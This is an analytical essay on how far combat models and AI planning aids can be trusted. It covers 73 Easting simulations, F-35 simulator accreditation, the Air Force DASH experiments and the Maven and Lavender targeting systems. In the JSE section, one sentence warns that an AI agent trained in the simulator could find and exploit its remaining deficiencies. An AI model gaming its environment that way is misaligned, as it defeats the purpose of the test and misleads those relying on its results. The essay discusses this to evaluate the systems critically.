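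The tests also assumed that crews would almost never make mistakes. The Navy had closed its fleet gunnery unit in 1960, and fighter squadrons in Vietnam spent much of their effort attacking ground targets. Some squadrons went to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile. Ault's team recommended an advanced fighter weapons school, which became TOPGUN.

Naval Air Systems Command called the mismatch between design and target a primary reason for the poor results, but judged that unreliability and poor maintenance had probably contributed more than design faults. The stage figures support that judgement. If crews had fired as well in combat as in the tests of new missiles, but the equipment had performed as it did in combat, the success rate would have risen only to 19 per cent. If the equipment had worked as well as it did in those tests, but crews had made their usual combat errors,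 the rate would have reached 39 per cent. However, the stages don't fully separate the causes. A shot from too far away counts as a crew error even when the computer gave the crew the wrong range, and a missile that loses a turning target may look like one that malfunctioned.

According to CSBA, the Sparrow's success rate was still only 11 per cent in the air campaigns of 1972–73, after the report. It reached 51 per cent in the Gulf War, with newer versions of the missile and against a different air force.

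### Rebuilding the Battle of 73 Easting

Before the ground war against Iraq, American planners expected heavy losses. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies historical combat, cites a reported military estimate from December 1990 of 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead. About 240 troops died across the whole Coalition. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996), then at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that serves the Pentagon, found that every published forecast had been too high. The closest was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. He used the Battle of 73 Easting to examine why.

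On 26 February 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard, near a map line called 73 Easting. The leading troop, with nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, while the Americans had lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire and another vehicle apparently to friendly fire.

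A team surveyed the battlefield within months, and a contractor compiled the position, movement and heading of each vehicle over time. Participants then watched a re-creation in SimNet, a network of vehicle simulators, and pointed out mistakes. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) describes how IDA moved the re-creation into Janus, an Army combat model that can represent individual tanks. The data arrived on paper, so the analysts entered it by hand and drew a route for every American vehicle.

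The analysts then simulated the battle in Janus, looked for odd behaviour, and changed the data and the model's settings to match the results to history. In the finished version, or base case, the Americans lost an average of two vehicles and the Iraqis 86. That is close to the real result, although the real Iraqi total includes later counterattacks and may cover more fighting than the simulated one. The match is weak evidence that Janus was accurate, because the analysts had adjusted the model to produce it.

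### Biddle's alternative battles

Biddle used the model to refight the battle under different conditions, concentrating on two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had parked their tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which did not stop shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observers also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began. He could also remove the Americans' thermal sights, which let them see through the sandstorm, or their control of the air, which had led Iraqi crews to stay away from their tanks.

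| Run | What changed from the base case | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | Nothing | 2 |
| A | Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | almost 50 |
| B | Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| C | Iraqis receive a warning | about 2 |
| D | Iraqis receive a warning; no US thermal sights | 39 |
| E | No US thermal sights | 16 |
| F | No US thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| G | US vehicles arrive strung out | more than 25 |

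In run A, with both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost nearly 50 of their 68 vehicles. They would have lost about five if the effects simply added together, since digging in adds three losses and a warning adds almost none. Losses were much higher because either mistake alone gave the Americans enough of an opening to destroy the defence. A tank in a deep enough hole stays hidden until its commander, looking out of the hatch, sees a target. It then drives up a ramp to fire. The American crews could see more than 1,600 metres farther through their sights than the Iraqis could, but in run A they had nothing to see until the two sides were close, and by then the Iraqi crews were ready.

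Biddle concluded that advanced weapons magnify the consequences of an enemy's mistakes but give far less advantage over an enemy who makes few. He argued against a popular view that the war had revealed a technological revolution in warfare. He also warned the Pentagon against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

### Objections to the alternative battles

When the US Army ran its own versions in Janus, improving the Iraqi positions did not produce anything like the losses in run A. Biddle replied that the Army had put the Iraqi tanks in shallow holes with their turrets always exposed, which only partly corrected the mistake, and that its results resembled his own runs B and C. This explains the disagreement, but it also means that his most striking number depends heavily on how deep the simulated holes were. No Iraqi unit in the battle had fought from deeper holes, so the battle could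 not show whether Janus modelled them correctly.

Janus also gave every crew American standards of skill unless an analyst specified otherwise. The simulated Iraqis therefore aimed, coordinated their fire and maintained their vehicles much better than the real ones. Biddle acknowledges this and treats run A as a nearly faultless defence rather than a forecast of how the Republican Guard would have fared with better-dug positions and a warning. The base case still matched the battle, which is odd given such capable Iraqis. Perhaps most of them died before their skill could matter, or perhaps some other setting was wrong in the opposite direction. We cannot tell which from the real battle, and the answer affects how far to trust the other runs.

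Another weakness is that the vehicles kept to their historical routes in every run, apart from the delays Biddle imposed in run G. Captain H. R. McMaster, who commanded the leading troop, told him that his plan would have been the same under the changed conditions. But after losing ten vehicles, real commanders might have abandoned the plan and stopped, pulled back or waited for the heavier divisions behind them, so the figure of 50 losses could be far too high even if Janus calculated every shot correctly.

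Biddle's argument also draws on evidence from outside Janus. US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks without the Army's thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, a skilled opposing force with simulated Iraqi-type tanks almost always beats visiting units in modern American ones. Both facts suggest that skill matters a great deal, but neither supports the particular loss figures in his table.

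### Why one battle cannot validate a model

A simple model might predict an attacker's losses by multiplying three numbers: how many defenders manage to shoot, how many shots each one fires, and the chance that a shot destroys a vehicle. To reproduce a battle in which the attacker lost one vehicle, an analyst could assume that 20 defenders fired once each with a 5 per cent chance of a kill, or that two defenders fired five times each with a 10 per cent chance. Both versions predict one loss. If 80 defenders manage to shoot in the next battle, the first version predicts four losses and the second predicts 40.

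Chance weakens the comparison further. If losses at 73 Easting were independent chance events, a single loss would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number of 0.03 to 5.6. The result would therefore be consistent with a model that predicted five losses as well as one that predicted one. Data from more battles would narrow the range, but wars are rare and cannot be repeated, and the next may involve different weapons, terrain and enemies.

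Fitting a second model to the same event doesn't help much either, because two models could reproduce one battle for different reasons and predict different results for the next. Daniels and Petty (2012), in *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, rebuilt the battle in VR-Forces, and they too modified the settings for weapons and vehicles.

Critics had warned for years that combat models rested on too little evidence. In 1975 John Stockfisch of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, called for "a major reallocating of talent from model building to fundamental empirical work", as quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In 1980 the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, described the scientific understanding of war as "relatively primitive".

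The best-known criticism of combat models came from people who built them. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) called the Defense Department's way of developing and using these models "fatally flawed". It argued that the department was spending heavily on linking models together while giving far too little attention to whether their contents were true. It also said that developers seldom evaluated their models well and that users were often confused about what the models assumed. The paper proposed a new office to sponsor historical research and experiments, and to publish comparisons between models, including disagreements over what the comparisons meant. The office would not issue central approvals, because a model's suitability depends on the study it is used for. The paper even questioned the word "validation", which might suggest a precision that the study of war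 cannot offer.

### Using a model without trusting its forecast

Davis and Blumenthal wanted analysts to keep using models, but less as "answer machines" than as a way of organising knowledge and exploring possibilities. A model that gets the losses wrong may still rank two plans correctly, for example if it predicts twice the actual losses for both. It may also reveal a weakness that nobody had considered.

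The Sparrow's success rate was 23 per cent in fleet firings at home but 13 per cent in combat. Naval Air Systems Command reports that the simpler Sidewinder did better in both settings, so a planner who used the home firings only to rank the two missiles would have ranked them correctly. A planner who compared their specifications would probably have chosen the Sparrow, which had a longer range and a larger warhead, and could attack in any weather and from any direction. That comparison would have left out poor reliability, which hurt the Sparrow much more than the Sidewinder.

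Even a ranking of options therefore needs evidence that the model's errors do not favour one of them. Analysts can measure some inputs directly, such as how often a motor fires or how far a gunner can see through dust with a given sight. They can vary the inputs they cannot measure and check whether the same option stays ahead. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, urges modellers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset and to include "soft" factors, even though some critics think this makes a model less rigorous. Omitting crew skill from Janus, for example, meant assuming that Iraqi crews were as skilled as American ones.

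Varying a simulation's inputs cannot reveal an effect that its model omits, so a weakness found in a simulation also needs to be checked outside it. An exercise could test Biddle's central claim. Defenders would fight the same attackers repeatedly, sometimes from behind piles of sand and sometimes from deep positions with ramps, and would receive a warning in half of the fights from each type of position. If Biddle was right, the attackers would suffer few losses when the defenders had only the deep positions or only the warning, but many times as many when they had both.

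## The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment: approving a combat simulator for testing

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) is a combat simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. The Pentagon wanted the results of 64 test missions in it before deciding on full-rate production of the F-35 stealth fighter. The JSE had to produce official evidence, whereas Biddle's alternative battles supported an argument about the Gulf War, and readers who doubted Janus could ignore them. The programme expected to finish the JSE in 2017, but pilots didn't fly the missions until September 2023.

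### Why test ranges were not enough

The F-35's operational test had to show whether crews could carry out their missions against a modern enemy, which would have many radars, missile batteries and fighters working together. American test ranges cannot present that many modern threats at once.

The ranges partly fill the gap with radar signal emulators, reprogrammable devices that imitate the signals and tracking of modern air defence radars. The range in Nevada had 16 by early 2019. They moved slowly between ranges, according to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2020. The programme began sending 13 of them to a sea range in California in August 2019, had them ready the following April, and used them for four trials in July.

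Live missions can also fail as tests. In February and March 2019, problems with range networks, poorly integrated emulators and inexperienced operators spoiled a series of trials, according to DOT&E. The test team stopped flying against the emulators until June.

Open-air flights still made up more than half of the test. The 2022 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the 64 simulator trials made up 42 per cent of the required mission trials, which implies about 88 in the air. But DOT&E considered the JSE the only place, other than combat against a comparably armed enemy, where testers could evaluate the F-35 adequately. Secrecy was probably another reason to use a simulator, because foreign intelligence could record any radar and jamming techniques the jet used over an open range.

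### Real software in a simulated battle

Pilots fly the JSE from cockpits with visual displays, while other people operate the simulated threats. The terrain, targets, weapons and enemy defences are digital models. Lockheed Martin provides the model of the aircraft, called F-35 In-A-Box, which runs the jet's actual software on commercial workstations.

Using the real software removes one source of error, because the simulator's builders don't have to guess how the F-35 combines its sensor readings into a picture for the pilot. However, the readings still come from models. If the simulated radar detects a distant aircraft too early, the real software will process that detection correctly and show the pilot the enemy sooner than he would see it in flight.

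Lockheed was developing an earlier simulator, VSim, until the programme office moved the work to a government team in 2015. The team still depended on Lockheed for the F-35 In-A-Box model, and problems with licensing it later delayed updates to the JSE.

### Comparing the simulator with flights

Engineers began verifying and validating the JSE in mid-2019. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation Used in Operational Test* (2016) required testers to describe the measures they would use to compare live and simulated results, and the range of conditions they would cover. A test team that chose its measures after seeing the results could pick those on which the two agreed.

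The team compared the JSE with F-35 flight-test data both component by component and as a whole system, according to the 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. DOT&E wanted some of the flight data to come from missions against the emulators, with instruments that tracked the mock battle. It warned that without such data, the simulator's results could mislead Congress and the military about the aircraft.

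An illustrative calculation shows how much flying a comparison may need. Suppose the F-35 detects a certain radar at distances that vary between flights with a standard deviation, σ, of 4 miles. The testers want an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the simulator's average is wrong by δ miles, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If they can run the simulator often enough to know its average precisely, the approximate number of flights they need is

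n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

n is about 8 flights for an error of 4 miles and about 32 for an error of 2 miles. Those flights cover only one radar, at one altitude and one angle of approach. Five radars, three altitudes and three angles make 45 combinations, which would take 360 flights even at 8 flights each. Testers therefore spread their flights across the conditions and analyse them together, which works only if performance changes fairly smoothly from one condition to the next.

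Checking components separately can also miss faults in how they work together. A missile model might match real firings when it receives the target's position ten times a second, but miss the target in the full simulator because the radar model updates that position only every two seconds. In October 2022, the accreditation authority rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass. The team was then focusing on the system-level checks, which DOT&E expected to uncover more problems.

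### Six years of delays

The expected date for the simulator or its trials moved repeatedly:

| Date of estimate | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2017 |
| Before May 2019 | Autumn 2019 |
| May 2019 | July 2020 |
| Late 2020 | Mid-to-late 2021 |
| December 2021 | No official date |
| October 2022 | August 2023 |
| Actual trials | September 2023 |

DOT&E reported that the government team had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation. In its 2019 report, DOT&E called the first validation results positive and thought the simulator was on course for the following summer. But GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office found that the JSE did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, and stopped further testing in it until engineers fixed the problems. Pandemic travel restrictions made it harder for separate teams to fix faults that involved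 several models.

Three research institutions reviewed the project in 2021, including the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had built the AlphaDogfight simulator. They concluded that the JSE needed more money, more staff and stronger support from everyone involved.

F-35 production went ahead before the tests were finished. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon was buying up to 152 aircraft a year and would own a third of its planned fleet before the full-rate decision. Any fault the tests revealed could then require expensive changes to aircraft already in service. By the end of September 2023, the American services had received or were due to receive 628 production F-35s. The simulator trials came too late to inform most of the early purchases, though they could still influence later aircraft, upgrades and tactics.

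### Accreditation with 65 known deficiencies

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE for the operational test on 1 September 2023, "with limitations". The programme office certified it as ready on the recommendation of the operational test agency, which runs such tests independently of the developers. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements. They affected F-35 In-A-Box and the simulated battlespace, as well as models of friendly and enemy systems.

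DOT&E reviewed how the testers planned to work around the deficiencies, judged that the test would be adequate, and allowed it to proceed. This decision may have been sound. For example, a missile model that is wrong only at very low altitude would not affect the results if every shot in the test were fired at high altitude. But DOT&E did not describe the individual deficiencies or explain the limitations in its annual report, so outsiders cannot check whether they affected the trials.

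The pilots flew all 64 trials for the official record that month:

| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defending against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defending against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Attacking enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences in one mission | 31 |

Because people had to fly every mission, the JSE could not produce the thousands of repetitions possible with software pilots. Even if the F-35s had succeeded in all 11 missions against enemy aircraft, the lower limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would have been about 72 per cent. This calculation assumes that the missions were alike and the simulator was perfect. DOT&E's annual report lists the types of trial but not their outcomes.

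DOT&E published its full test report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) reports that the decision was originally planned for December 2019 and attributes the repeated delays to the JSE. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) confirms that the programme completed the simulator before reaching full-rate production.

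### DoD Manual 5000.102

The Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.102 on 9 December 2024, nine months after approving production. The manual replaced three DOT&E memoranda, including the 2016 guidance. It applies to simulations that provide official results in place of live data that an operational test would otherwise require. It also covers simulations used in live-fire tests, which examine how well systems survive attacks and how much damage their weapons do.

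An accreditation plan first sets the criteria for passing, including how much uncertainty in the results is acceptable. Testers then design the validation around those criteria. They have to justify statistically how much live data they need, and collect it under conditions directly comparable with the simulated missions. The manual also calls for repeated cycles in which testers predict a result with the simulation and check it against fresh data from a live test, and engineers then correct the model.

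Under the manual, the operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulation for an operational test. For major programmes under its oversight, DOT&E reviews the validation plans and analyses the results independently. These programmes must have accreditation before the official runs unless DOT&E grants a waiver. This gives the testers a clearer role than they had with the F-35, where the test agency made a recommendation and the programme's own executive committee accredited the JSE.

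Validators also have to distinguish statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as they collect more data, from systematic error, which does not. Thirty flights give a more precise estimate of the average detection range than eight, but if the instrument always reads two miles too high, the estimate will still be about two miles too high.

The manual allows some use of simulations where live data are missing. Testers may extrapolate from physical laws, compare the simulation with a more detailed model, vary uncertain inputs, or ask experts to review the simulation. They must report the resulting limitations and uncertainty. These methods differ greatly in strength. The laws of motion give good reason to expect a bomb dropped from an untested height to fall much as the model predicts, but no comparable law predicts when an enemy commander will switch on his radars.

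The manual allows a simulator to have faults, but the programme manager must track every known deficiency, and the accreditation report must explain how much the uncertainty matters for the intended use. The 65 deficiencies would therefore not automatically have stopped the 2023 trials under the new rules.

### An enemy known from intelligence

Comparing the JSE with F-35 flights can show that it represents the F-35 well, but provides much weaker evidence of how well it represents the enemy, because no Chinese or Russian air defence crew takes part in an American test.

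Even a good match with the emulators could be misleading, because both the emulators and the simulated threats depend on what American intelligence knows about foreign equipment. Suppose analysts overestimate an enemy radar's power by 21 per cent, and engineers use that figure in both the emulator and the JSE. The distance at which a receiver can detect a radar signal rises with the square root of the transmitted power, if nothing else changes, so the F-35 would detect the radar from about 10 per cent too far away in both. The flights and the simulation would agree, but a pilot in combat would receive the warning later than in either.

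Enemy tactics are harder still. A real commander could switch off most of his radars, use decoys or accept heavy losses to draw the F-35s into range. Testers can simulate these choices, but they cannot learn from the simulation how likely a real enemy is to make them.

Training an AI agent in the JSE would also be a different purpose from the one accredited in 2023. A workaround that was adequate for the pilots' 64 trials might be inadequate for an agent, which could find and exploit a remaining deficiency over millions of practice runs.

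### A new software version needs new approval

The JSE is now part of a larger organisation that supports training as well as testing. The Air Force planned to open a second site at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada by the end of 2025, according to the *F-35 Lightning II* entry in DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025. The site would have up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits. The F-35 cockpits would initially use the version of the aircraft model from the 2023 trials.

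A simulated missile that flies slightly too far may not matter when a squadron is practising radio calls, but it could distort a test that measures how many F-35s survive. In 2020, the programme office moved management of the JSE to its training branch, and DOT&E worried about whether the simulator would stay accurate enough for scored tests. The 2024 manual's rules on operational tests do not cover ordinary training sessions.

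The next operational test in the JSE will use a new version of F-35 In-A-Box, 30S08, which corresponds to newer aircraft software. Engineers began integrating it at Patuxent River in August 2024. They planned to deliver an initial version by the end of 2025, after limited checks that the update had not broken existing functions but before the validation needed for an operational test.

The programme planned to continue validating the new version through fiscal year 2026 and complete accreditation at Patuxent River early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DOT&E gives July to September 2027 as the target for accreditation at both sites. If the Patuxent River schedule holds, accreditation there will come more than two years after integration began, although the buildings, cockpits and much of the simulated world already existed.

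The aircraft will keep changing in the meantime. The F-35's 30R08 software alone had gone through at least 13 versions by the end of September 2025. DOT&E wants a new F-35 In-A-Box for each release that adds capabilities, but the programme had a contract for only one delivery after the release due in 2026. DOT&E called this unacceptable. Without further deliveries, pilots in the simulator would test an older F-35 than the one their squadrons fly.

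## The DASH experiments: software and officers planning the same air missions

The US Air Force has tested AI planning aids in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, where companies write software and military crews try it out. This is much faster than the testing of the JSE, which engineers spent four years validating before pilots flew its official trials. In the best-known DASH result, from September 2025, evaluators judged 97 per cent of one tool's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The published accounts don't give the number of plans in either group.

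Most of the human participants were air battle managers, who direct fighters from a radar station or aircraft, as Gene Lee once did. During a fight, they also decide how to respond to each new threat and what to send. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each round in 2025 covered one small part of that work.

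### DASH 1: which actions are possible

In April 2025, four company teams and one team of military programmers built tools that worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. The actions included attack, rescue and resupply. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual equipment, then similar ones with the new software.

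Henley (2025), an Air Force public affairs writer, gives the official account in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. She reports that average decision time fell "seven-fold" when people used the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with errors "on par with human error". She doesn't give the times in minutes, the number of answers or the share judged valid.

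The order of the runs may have favoured the software. Both Henley and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describe the run without software as coming first. By the second run the crews had already practised on a similar scenario, so they might have been faster even with their old equipment. Testers can correct for this by having half the crews use the software first.

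### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

For the second round, in July 2025, six company teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for a target. The options included aircraft, Army missile defence batteries and Navy destroyers. The software read each order and ranked the options, often with an explanation. Developers sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute practice simulations and changed their code in response to feedback.

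Participants and officials have given several different figures for this round:

| Source of the figure | Time with software | Time without | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | under 10 seconds | not given | 30 times as many |
| Colonel John Ohlund, project director | 16 times faster | not given | 30 times as many |
| Major General Robert Claude, Space Force representative | about 8 seconds | about 16 minutes | 10 against 3 |
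| Senior Airman Besner Carranza, participant | "much faster" (DefenseScoop's words) | about 10 minutes | not given |

By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the second number in its opening line. Ohlund's much smaller figure may include the time people took to use the software's answers, but none of the accounts explains the difference.

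The option counts don't match either, since ten plans is only about three times as many as three. The U.S. Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem for each company, so the total depends heavily on which companies' tools the Air Force counted.

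Claude said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor but fails to allow for cloud. An officer could easily miss this error because the weapon would suit the target on a clear day. Claude blamed the plans' flaws on the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

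The official release reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This is consistent with Claude's criticism if people made mistakes at a similar rate. The release also reports that a single change to one algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The wording suggests a later estimate rather than a measured result.

### DASH 3: planning the whole mission

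In the third round, in September 2025, software and people had the harder task of producing complete courses of action, which could include routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Seven teams again built the tools, and Canadian and British personnel joined the Americans. Some problems were familiar, such as planning an air strike. Others involved investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship.

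*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the software could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for people's plans. Ohlund said the software was up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to one would save 95 per cent of the time, so he may again have been measuring something else.

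Ohlund partly explains why people did so badly in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training and pressured them with a one-hour limit. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual weapons data, because approving new software for classified networks can take months.

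People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and data on missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered the details, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

The result could still matter in a war, when a staff might well face unfamiliar problems with little time, and software that stores every missile's performance would be useful. But the human planners' 48 per cent is weak evidence of how well they would plan an ordinary air strike on their own network, and the accounts don't give separate scores for the familiar problems.

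The Air Force also compared the best tool with what appears to be the overall human score, 48 per cent. Choosing the best of several tools makes a high score more likely, even if all of them are equally good. Suppose seven tools each have a true success rate of 85 per cent and the judges score 30 plans from each. The highest score will average about 93 per cent. Luck of that size is too small to explain the gap between the best tool and the humans, but it could make the tool look better than it is. A second test on new problems would give a fairer estimate of the tool's success rate.

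The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. This was only a limited test of how the plans handled weather, and a tool that ignored cloud, as in Claude's example, might not have been marked down for it. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce. That is encouraging, but a plan that uses only real weapons and correct data can still overlook the weather.

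Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had begun as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people had to finish those plans, the comparison should also include the time they spent doing so.

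### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which linked the three earlier tasks. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third built plans around the matches. Each tool could come from a different company, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

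Linking tools can also compound their errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If each is right 97 per cent of the time, all three will be right 91 per cent of the time.

According to Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but with the software it could complete five or six in the same time. The team had also had a week to practise, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. The crews were also "expert evaluators" of software they were helping to improve, so their results may show how well the tools suited them rather than how well a new crew would do.

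In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that early trends resembled those of the previous rounds but that data analysis was still under way. A Space Force member led the crew in a later round. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on the participants' workload, but gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

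### What counted as a workable plan

The accounts of DASH 3 don't define "viable and tactically valid", although the main result depends on what it means. It could mean that a plan breaks no obvious rule, for example that every aircraft has enough fuel and every weapon can reach its target. Software that checks these figures automatically should nearly always pass that test, while people in a hurry may not. It could also mean that experienced officers think the plan would work against an enemy who reacts, which is closer to what a commander needs but much harder to score.

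The accounts don't identify the judges or indicate whether they knew which plans came from software. If they did know, their opinions of the tools might have made them too generous or too harsh. The organisers could have reduced this risk by putting all the plans into the same format and mixing them before scoring. Having two judges score each plan separately would also have shown how much the result depended on personal opinion.

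The accounts also do not report whether any chosen plan succeeded in the air or in a simulator, so viability was a judgement about what would probably work. Running the plans against a simulated enemy would provide another check, but its reliability would depend on how accurately the simulation modelled that enemy.

### More good plans and more bad ones

Speed and option counts can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. A staff takes 16 minutes to write three plans, two sound and one unsound. A tool with the same error rate writes 90 plans in ten seconds, of which 60 are sound and 30 are unsound. The officer in charge now has 30 times as many plans of both kinds to choose from.

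She can check a plan carefully in two minutes, which catches nine unsound plans in ten. Checking all 90 would take three hours, so she works down the list and accepts the first that passes. If every sound plan passes, the chance that any given plan passes is

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/10) = 0.7

She therefore checks about 1.4 plans on average, which takes just under three minutes. About one in 21 of the plans she accepts is unsound.

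If she is rushed, she might spend only 20 seconds on each plan and catch half of the unsound ones. She will then accept a plan after 24 seconds on average, but one in five of those she accepts will be unsound. Over 20 problems, the quick method takes eight minutes and lets through four unsound plans, compared with 57 minutes and about one unsound plan for the careful method.

A staff that needs 16 minutes per problem would finish fewer than four in an hour, so the tool helps a great deal if the officer uses the time it saves to check its plans. Automation bias could lead her to accept the plans with little checking. A careful check is also less reliable when the fault is subtle, such as the wrong sensor for cloudy weather.

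The calculation assumes that unsound plans are scattered randomly through the list. If the tool does not account for cloud, its first 20 plans may all use the same unsuitable weapon, and moving to the next one will not help. Good ranking, by contrast, would put sound plans near the top. The share of top-ranked plans that are sound would therefore be more useful to the officer than the total number of options. Testers would also need to measure how often people catch unsound plans. The DASH accounts give neither figure.

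### Starsage: giving information directly to pilots

Most DASH tools gave battle managers options to consider. In August 2025, the Air Force and Navy tried Starsage, which gives fighter pilots some of the information that battle managers normally provide. Its developer, the American company Raft, had already demonstrated it at DASH 1, according to Intelligence Community News' *Raft demos StarSage and [R] AIMS*.

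Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes the August trial with F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s in a joint exercise. As pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's flying orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When pilots asked about threats, it reported a group of five enemy aircraft. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask for human direction.

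Both exchanges gave pilots information rather than telling them where to fly, despite the headline. Starsage also worked from a simulated sensor feed. The trial therefore gives some evidence that the software could interpret such a feed and communicate with pilots, but much less about how it would handle a real radar picture, where contacts can merge, disappear or turn out to be friendly.

Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that Starsage improves accuracy and lets pilots make decisions in seconds that once took minutes. The Fox report includes no response times, error counts or comparison with a human battle manager to support this. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relays the Fox report, so it isn't independent confirmation. In a press release about an earlier exercise, Raft claims that Starsage tracked live aircraft missions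 with "near-perfect accuracy", again without a figure.

Mishra also claimed that the technology could have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington. But according to investigators cited by Fox News, the helicopter's pilots never heard a crucial instruction because another radio transmission blocked it. Better advice sent over the same radio could have been lost the same way.

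Starsage's accuracy should be easier to measure than the quality of a DASH plan, because the organisers of an exercise know the number and positions of the enemy aircraft. They could give Starsage and human battle managers the same sensor feed, then count missed groups and wrong positions and time each reply. They would also need to vary the number of pilots asking for help. Mishra's main argument for Starsage is that each pilot gets a separate software agent, while one human battle manager has to serve several, so any speed advantage should grow when many pilots call at once.

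## Maven and Lavender: target-recommendation systems used in war

Unlike the DASH tools, which planned imaginary missions, the Maven Smart System and Lavender have been used in real wars. American forces use Maven to find targets and match weapons to them, and relied on it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Israeli intelligence officers have described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, an account the Israeli military denies. Far more information is public about how fast the two systems produced targets than about how often those targets were correct.

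### From an image to an approved target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment in searching drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google was its first AI contractor but did not renew the contract after more than 3,000 employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines the image search with maps, intelligence and a process for approving strikes.

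The first step is object detection. Developers train a computer vision model on many images in which people have marked tanks, trucks and other objects. The model learns to score how closely each part of a new image resembles each type of object, and the software draws a box wherever a score passes a threshold. SoylentNews reports that Maven's models learned from millions of marked images. Yellow boxes show potential targets, and blue boxes show friendly forces and areas that crews must not strike.

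Maven then combines the detections with radar data, intercepted signals and other information from more than 150 sources. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

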